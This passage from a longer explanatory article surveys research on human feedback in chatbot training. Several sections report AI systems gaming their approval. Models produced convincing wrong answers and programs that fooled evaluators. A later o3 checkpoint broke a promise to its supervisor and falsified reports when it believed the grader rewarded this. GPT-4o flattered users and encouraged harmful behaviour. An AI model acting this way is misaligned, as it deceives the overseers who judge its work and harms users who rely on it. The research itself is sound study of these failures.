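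Ghafouri and colleagues then examined whether inconsistent annotators affect the final verdict. This time they measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. The less consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half.

The PluriHarms paper reports that dropping the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts in a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators at a time. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half could vote, and 11 when only the less consistent half could. Out of 150 prompts, 17 changes would be about 11%, while 17 and 11 together would be about 18.7%, so the published figure may count both sets of changes. The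 paper's summary also gives a 13-point shift in the overall average, but dropping one of two equal halves that differ by 13.2 points would shift it by about 6.6 points.

The measure could also penalise careful people. Someone who rates five self-harm prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because the prompts range from mild to extreme will look less consistent than someone who rates them all about 95. Ratings near the top of the scale have little room to vary, which could explain some of the link between consistency and strictness.

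### Noise, bias or boredom?

One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that a better statistical model of the ratings could deal with the problem by allowing for each annotator's strictness and reliability, and for the difficulty of each item. The researchers answer that the errors lean towards leniency, and that a missing opinion needs different treatment from an unstable one. The first point doesn't refute the reply, since the model's setting for each annotator's strictness is designed to capture leniency. The second is stronger, because no statistical model can recover an opinion the annotator never had. But the researchers did not fit a richer model to see how much it would fix.

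Averaging over many people is a simpler remedy, but the PluriHarms pairs suggest that it removes only some of the effect of wording. For the two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, yet the average ratings were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3, because people moved in both directions and the changes cancelled out. For the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If those requests are equivalent, the wording caused a shared error of about 15 points, which adding more annotators would not remove.

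Inattention probably explains some cases, such as the rating of 47 for a repeated message. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it cannot explain everything, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent. The ratings of the three equivalent pairs give this some support. Only 5% of annotators changed their rating of the harmless Goldman Sachs questions by more than 30 points, compared with 22% and 24% for the two technical pairs. Random clicking should have affected all three about equally. However, skimming would affect ratings more when a request is full of technical terms, so low effort could still explain the difference.

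Nobody has yet shown how much inconsistent ratings affect a finished chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues did not compare reward models trained with and without them, and they call the effect on trained models an open question. As a cheap check, they propose showing annotators some items again after at least 20 others. Repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a cost of $5,000.

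Repeating a question to the same annotator would not reveal that different annotators interpret it differently. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting, and both would pass the check. This is a particular risk with instructions like Anthropic's, which leave annotators to decide what "helpful" means.

### Whose judgement should count?

Whether such differences are a problem depends on what the developer wants from annotators. Coyne, a philosopher, distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide. They can provide evidence about something independent of the designers, either a fact or what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, which means that their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree. Each role calls for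 different people and a different question:

| Role | Whom to ask | Example of a question | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Treat it as error; designers can overrule |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Look for the right answer; a majority vote may do |
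| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Record the split |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Settle it by a fair procedure |

Coyne places InstructGPT under extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences" and chose contractors who agreed with them. He places Anthropic's project under evidence because the researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd" and did not filter annotators by agreement. He also places Sparrow under evidence, since whether a reply offers financial advice sounds like a matter of fact. That classification is less certain, because DeepMind wrote the rules and its annotators were also extending the company's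 judgement to new conversations.

Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of collecting labels. For example, a company that wants the public's view of offensiveness should not remove annotators for disagreeing with its staff. Coyne also criticises OpenAI's instruction to check that replies are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", because it does not specify by whose standard. Some annotators might apply company policy, some their own values and others their idea of what the public thinks, and the reward model would learn a mixture of these standards.

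He recommends separate procedures for separate questions. People with relevant knowledge should judge answers about medical dosages, and a sample of the community should judge whether language is offensive. The company can decide the chatbot's tone for itself. He thinks a representative group with authority should decide whether a chatbot takes sides in a political controversy. A lone contractor doesn't have that authority, and a representative group has it only if the company agrees to be bound by the group's decision. This approach costs more, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give each set of answers when, for example, the most accurate reply is also offensive.

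If an annotator is supplying evidence, a rating they would change tomorrow is weak and deserves less weight. Discarding it for inconsistency is harder to justify if the annotator has something like a vote, because elections don't require voters to show that they would vote the same way next week.

### When people know they are training an AI

People asked a question like "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" also learn what their answer is for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* that knowing this can change what people do. They ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so turning down an unfair split costs that player money.

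Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would teach an AI to play the game. Those participants were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after learning that their decisions no longer trained anything.

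In an earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, the same researchers asked whether people still change their behaviour when they gain nothing from the AI's training. The title gives their answer. The reason for the change could be an intuitive response to social norms or a deliberate calculation, and Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) ran three further experiments on this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*

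Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people normally accept an offer of $2 out of $10, but only 45% do when they believe they are training an AI. A model trained on the second group's answers would ideally predict 45%, which is 15 points too low as an estimate of how people ordinarily behave. It may still be a better guide to how an AI ought to behave, because people who think about the consequences for others may be taking the question more seriously.

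The experiments involved small sums of money and a well-known norm of fairness, so the effect could be weaker or different for ratings of chatbot replies. Professional annotators generally know they are training an AI. If knowing this changes their answers, it could affect a whole dataset, and comparing annotators with one another would not reveal the change.

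## Training on approval: answers that convince people without being right

Attentive annotators with settled opinions can still approve a wrong answer, because they often cannot check the facts behind it. A chatbot trained on their approval is rewarded for answers that look correct to them. If annotators can check the answers, only correct ones will look correct, but if they cannot, the chatbot can also be rewarded for wrong answers that look convincing.

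Take 100 questions, of which annotators can check 90. For the other ten, the true answer is complicated and annotators approve it 60% of the time, while a simpler, more confident answer wins approval 90% of the time. These invented numbers give the following result:

| | Approved, of the 90 they can check | Approved, of the 10 they cannot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that gives the correct answer | 90 | 6 | 96 |
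| System that gives the answer that looks correct | 90 | 9 | 99 |

The two systems give identical answers to the first 90 questions, so the whole difference in reward comes from the other ten, where the system that is sometimes wrong earns more. A test made of questions that people can easily check would not reveal any difference between them.

### Reporting the facts or predicting the human

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem through an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. People watch the diamond through a camera. The system predicts what the camera would show after each possible series of actions, then carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

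To predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The researchers therefore consider training a "reporter", an added part that uses the system's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would supply the training answers for simple situations in which they are sure what happened. Two very different reporters could then do well:

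- A direct translator looks up what the system has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that.

If people label 1,000 simple videos correctly, both reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, match every label. If a trick in five of the videos fools the labellers, the direct translator matches 995 labels and the human simulator still matches all 1,000, so the mistakes favour the human simulator. The human simulator then fails when the actions become too complicated for people to follow, which is when an honest report matters most.

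More cameras and more attentive raters would help, and the researchers recommend many independent sensors. They do not want to rely on this, because a sufficiently sophisticated system might defeat the sensors too. Another approach uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that the human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so one proposal was to reward reporters that respond to what is really happening.

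The report is a search for ways a training method could fail, not a prediction that it will. According to the report, it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce when the labels contain no mistakes.

The same ambiguity affects broader ideas such as goodness. Suppose people label thousands of outcomes good or bad, and label a few harmful ones "good" because they look appealing. The rule "outcomes that are good" fits nearly all the labels, but "outcomes these people would label good" fits every one. A very capable system would probably be able to identify which rule its developers intended, but it might still follow the other one. Still, people usually learn the intended meanings of words from imperfect examples, and language models have learned much common sense from text full of errors. A few bad labels may therefore do little harm if the intended rule is easier to learn.

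*Counterarguing johnswentworth on RL from human feedback*, a post from an online debate about AI safety, responds to the argument that RLHF only trains systems to do what looks good to reviewers. It argues that whether systems learn to deceive people is an empirical question.

### Reading questions and computer programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known correct answers. One used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The other used APPS, a set of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, and each problem had 34 tests on average.

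The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on three rewards that stood in for human approval:

- For one reading model, a reward model imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments about such passages (the task-specific reward).
- For the other reading model, a reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots (the general reward).
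- For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

In a pilot study, people wrote two or three simple tests, and the programming reward copied this. The reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

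Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs the models produced before and after this training, without knowing which was which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

Several measures are needed to separate being correct from being accepted. Here is an invented model that gives 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones both before and after training:

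| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people accept | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Wrong answers that people accept | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Approval: all accepted answers | 60% | 75% |
| Correctness | 50% | 50% |
| Judgements that are mistaken | 30% | 45% |

A developer who measured only approval would see a 15-point improvement, although the model had become no more accurate and people had become worse at judging it. Wen and colleagues found much the same pattern:

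| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in correctness | little | little | little |
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Judgements that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, people accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24.1 percentage points for the first reading model and 18.3 for programming. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, people judged its answers less accurately than they would have by tossing a coin.

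Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the models were trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. When the researchers instead trained models on correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Before training, the reading model invented evidence that was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its choice. Before training, it had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which gave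 the mistake away. Training made its arguments more consistent and their errors of cause and effect harder to notice.

The trained programming model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while the earlier model's usually failed the first one. On one problem, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator accepted only the trained model's. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and a more tangled structure. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their simple tests, which training had rewarded the model for passing. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

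None of this requires an intention to mislead, because a convincing wrong answer simply earned more reward than an unconvincing one.

### A judge that never saw the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found two serious problems in the reading task. One was that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not check an answer and could reward little besides how plausible the argument sounded.

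The model in training also saw only the beginning of each passage, less than a tenth of the average passage's length. GPT-4o, another AI model, classified 86% to 89% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened passages. After Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

They then gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched to a newer model, asked it to reason before answering and improved the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to 50%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing. Its accuracy still didn't fall as its reward rose, so the original fall also depended on the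 older model or its instructions.

Wen and colleagues replied in a section published with an online version of the re-examination. They said they had deliberately built in the flaws to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text, and that they had neither rewarded nor prompted the model to deceive people. They added that many training programs cut off long texts. A reader commenting on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, objected that the original paper had presented its setup as natural and that later papers had cited it that way.

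We can therefore learn little from the reading experiment about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers. The model had almost no way to earn reward by being right, as if annotators could check none of the 100 questions in the first example. The experiment is still evidence that if training rewards only plausibility, the resulting answers can fool real people, even when they have the passage in front of them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so those measurements have been neither disputed nor confirmed.

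The programming result has held up better. The model saw shortened descriptions of about a third of the problems, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if these factors explained most of the effect, though they did not rerun that experiment. The reward in this task could at least detect some wrong programs, as a hurried human checker can.

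### Sounding sure

Evidence that people trust confident answers too much also comes from outside that training setup. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer in different styles. One instruction asked for a cautious, uncertain answer, as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic, another for an authoritative and persuasive one, and others for simple or complex language. Online annotators then judged 1,500 outputs without seeing these instructions. One group rated overall quality, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each output was.

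The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates. Annotators often missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive outputs than in cautious ones. They thought the cautious outputs contained more factual errors than outputs in the models' normal tone, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Rewarding a model based on these annotators' judgments of factual accuracy would discourage it from sounding cautious, even where caution made it more accurate.

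Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, which accounts for about 46% of their variation, and 0.53 with complexity. The correlations alone do not show that tone raised the scores, because better answers may also seem more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, because it shows that tone was associated with mistakes in judging the facts. However, those checks were not blind or independent, and the researchers acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

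Hosking and colleagues also found what they call preliminary evidence that training had already had this effect. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality scores. However, this is only one model, and it differed from the others in many other ways.

### When annotators are right and the model still learns the wrong thing

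A preference comparison does not record why an answer won, so annotators who choose the better answer every time can still teach a model something they did not intend. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) with a model they had deliberately trained to link an irrelevant habit to quality. When a request contained the words "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not.

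GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, ranked answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the pairs, the winning answer mentioned AI and the losing one didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.1%. People who ranked answers in a follow-up survey produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. This imbalance didn't require a preference for the word "AI". When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79% of the time.

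The reward model learned the opposite. It gave the higher score to the answer containing "AI" in 77% of such matched pairs, because answers containing the word had won more often in its training data. After RLHF, the share of answers mentioning AI rose from 19% to 100%. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward was enough to raise it from 19% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues also used this selection method to amplify nine other habits, including sexist claims, praise for Coca-Cola and a tendency towards self-preservation.

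This resembles SNLI, where "nobody" and "asleep" gave away the label, except that here the model being trained also wrote the examples. The researchers built the link between habit and quality on purpose, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. When good and poor answers were equally likely to show the habit, it did not spread. Several existing methods for making reward models more robust failed to stop the effect without lowering the quality of the answers.

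### Testing which goal a model learned

A model that pursues the grader's approval and a model that pursues what its developers want behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers have to create a conflict between the grader's approval and the developers' wishes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during a training run without safety training.

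They avoided stating the grader's preference in the request, since a capable model might recognise the test and play along. Instead they changed what the model believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might prefer single quotation marks in computer code and users double ones.
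2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used single quotation marks.

If the two copies differ in the direction the grader supposedly prefers, the model is tailoring its output to the grader. Including a rival party matters because a model given only the grader's preference might reasonably treat it as the users' preference too.

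Across 14 sets of programming tasks, versions of o3 from later in training sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but smaller and less certain on some others. When the conflict in the documents was between two of the parties other than the grader, the results changed much less during training.

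The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also describes a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. This table shows how often it broke the promise:

| | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Told that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
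|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late version was honest depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. A developer who saw only the 9% figure would have thought the late version more trustworthy than the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

The grader in this experiment was an automated program, so the results do not show that o3 had learned to please human annotators. The documents also described unusually explicit conflicts, and the versions tested were not the one OpenAI released. Still, the method correctly identified the favoured party in most tests on models the researchers had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The exception was the model trained to please users, which sided slightly with the grader in three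 of four sets of tasks. With that reservation, the results are direct evidence that more training can move a model from earning approval by coincidence towards acting in order to earn it.

### Helping annotators check

When annotators cannot tell whether an answer is right, developers can change what the annotators see or what they have to decide. For the robot hand, OpenAI added lines that made depth visible. The options for text are more varied, but there is less evidence for them.

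Giving evaluators more time would probably help them judge answers to QuALITY questions, though Wen and colleagues did not test this. Their evaluators had three minutes and misjudged more than 40% of answers even before RLHF. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they could not have read most of it. The correct answers in QuALITY came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Extra effort alone was not enough in the programming task, where evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540 before RLHF) and wrote slightly more tests, yet made more mistakes.

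Chandna and colleagues obtained the best result, a rise from 49% to 72%, by providing full source passages. When they removed the passages again, the judge did little better than guessing. The judge was an AI model, which can read a long passage in seconds. The model it was judging also received the passage, so the result does not show how much the judge's access contributed. The researchers also told the judge which quotations matched the passage word for word. This might help a hurried person more than the passage itself, since Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage and still accepted up to 70% of wrong answers.

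A single overall score hides factual errors. In another part of their study, Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores with separate reports of ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. Asking separate questions about truth and style lets a developer give truth more weight.

But the separate answers can carry the same bias, because assertive wording affected answers to a question about factual errors. The researchers also sometimes showed annotators an answer written for a different request. Annotators rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their reports of refusals and formatting mistakes were unaffected. Separate questions seem to work best for faults that are visible on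 the page. Consistent with this, annotators agreed more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64). Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, examples and training would reduce the problem without removing it.

An AI model can help people find flaws in an answer by writing a critique of it, arguing the opposite side or suggesting tests for a program. Wen and colleagues list these methods but note that researchers have rarely tried them on subtle, misleading errors. They did test an automatic warning, a probe that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a bad answer. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, the probe rated a flawed program as more suspect than a sound one 99.3% of the time. On programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, it did little better than chance. A warning system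 that catches deliberately trained flaws may therefore miss the errors that approval training produces.

Rewarding programs for passing every test, instead of just the two easiest, was more effective. It made the model more accurate and its mistakes less misleading. This was possible because someone had already written dozens of tests for each problem, whereas most questions people ask a chatbot have no tests.

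## GPT-4o in April 2025: user approval as a training signal

Chatbot developers also get judgements from people they don't pay. ChatGPT users can click a thumbs up or thumbs down under a reply, and in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model trained partly on those clicks. It flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

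### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

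OpenAI wrote that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew". A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine.

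OpenAI had checked the update before launch:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Live test | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Their own conversations with the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

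None of these checks measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI had discussed the risk, but its testers did not explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company launched the model because users in the live test had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The live test was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which training had already rewarded the model for earning.

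### What a thumbs up measures

ChatGPT users rate replies without the instructions that paid annotators usually get about what makes a reply good, and they are often judging a reply about their own plans, writing or behaviour. A thumbs-up can mean that the reply was correct, kind, quick or funny. Fewer people would answer a question such as "Is this accurate?" because it would take more effort. Many of those who did would be guessing, since people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know.

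Most people who rate a response probably do so soon after reading it. Someone told that quitting their job is a brave decision may not find out for months whether it was a good one. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI did not say in either account how many users click, or which ones. Clicking is voluntary, so this could matter a great deal. Suppose that delighted or offended people click 4% of the time, while people who are quietly satisfied or mildly disappointed click 1% of the time. With invented numbers for 1,000 users per reply, this could happen:

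| | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800, quietly | 600, delighted |
| Dissatisfied users | 200, offended | 400, mildly disappointed |
| Thumbs up | 8 | 24 |
| Thumbs down | 8 | 4 |
| Share of clicks that are positive | 50% | 86% |

More people are satisfied with the frank reply, but the clicks favour the flattering one.

### Several changes at once

Besides adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, the update changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

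Combining rewards can produce this kind of surprise. Suppose the frank reply scores 0.80 on all the other signals and the flattering one 0.60, while their scores from thumbs are 0.50 and 0.86, as in the table. If thumbs make up a share w of the total, the flattering reply wins when

0.60(1 − w) + 0.86w > 0.80(1 − w) + 0.50w,

which is true once w exceeds about 36%. With thumbs at 30%, the frank reply still wins. But if another change halves its lead on the other signals, the threshold falls to about 22%, and the flattering reply now wins. A developer who tested each change separately could find both harmless.

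OpenAI's accounts don't compare models trained with and without each change, so it is impossible to tell from them how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It is also unclear how new this signal was, because OpenAI describes it in the second account as an addition in this update but mentions the ratings in the first as something it already used in teaching its models.

The company promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over behaviour problems even if users in a live test seemed happy. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and base training more on long-term satisfaction. It planned to give users more ways to personalise ChatGPT, including a choice of personalities.

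### Did paid annotators also reward agreement?

Researchers had found signs of the problem in preference data well before this update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies from the Anthropic project whose annotators had largely decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected a reply's chance of being preferred, all else being equal.

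Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply annotators preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Annotators also favoured truthful replies.

Sharma and colleagues next wrote answers to people who believed one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake above a brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. The test was demanding because each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers also preferred the explained corrections overall, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers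 did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so their errors seem to come from being convinced by wrong answers rather than from enjoying agreement.

Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic before that stage, so human preferences were probably not the only cause.

Agreement is sometimes right, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, took this into account. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used an AI grader to judge whether users' claims were valid and how strongly each reply agreed with them. The grader matched the majority of human labellers on about 92% of test items. In the Anthropic data, the winning reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The researchers calculated the same gap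 for two other datasets:

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid crowd workers acting as users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreeing was appropriate. But the website's visitors, who voted on replies to their own messages, favoured agreement most strongly when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter. This fits the concern about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which also come from people judging replies to their own messages. It doesn't prove that concern right, because the three datasets also differ in their claims and replies.

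### How flattery affects people

Sycophancy was not limited to the withdrawn version of GPT-4o. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. According to their 2025 preprint, the tests ran from March to August 2025 and included GPT-5 and a version of GPT-4o from before the April update.

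In one of three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had randomly assigned each person to a version of GPT-4o that treated the person's actions as justified or one that treated them as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version:

- rated its answers 9% higher for quality;
- rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions;
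- trusted it more, both for its competence (8%) and its integrity (9%);
- felt more in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale;
- were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point.

A developer relying on the ratings would have chosen the flattering version. In the other two experiments, participants read about a dilemma, imagined themselves in it, and wrote to the other person involved. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its effect on their judgement.

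These experiments compared flattery with disapproval, so some of the difference could come from people's reaction to criticism. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. When 500 people tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those people tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

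In another of their studies, 1,364 people were randomly assigned to use one of the chatbots or none for three weeks. Users of the flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people. Yet they consistently found its conversations more helpful, and felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues found the drawback by asking about people's lives outside the chatbot. If OpenAI asked these users only about their satisfaction with the chatbot, even weeks later, their answers would probably still favour flattery.

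### Newer models and personalisation

Sycophancy persisted after the GPT-4o episode. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written to get them to agree with a particular user. Placing a profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a user's personality also raised the rate, even when it came from a different user, while a long analytical text slightly lowered it.

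This result supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. It also suggests that personalisation, one of the company's remedies, carries its own risk. The researchers supplied the profiles and messages, so the experiment does not show how often such agreement happens in ordinary use.

### Voting for anonymous answers

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a message, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry formula, as in the robot experiments, and ranks the models.

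Visitors tend to prefer long, neatly formatted replies. The operators introduced a correction for this in August 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, they added differences in style to the formula. For length alone, it becomes

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

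γ, the effect of length, is estimated from the votes at the same time as the models' strengths. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time, which is log-odds of 0.58, and A's replies are twice as long as B's. The length term is then γ × 1/3. If γ is 1, length explains 0.33 of the 0.58, and the remaining 0.24 corresponds to a win rate of only 56%.

The real correction also covers headings, bold text and lists, but length mattered most. The correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third.

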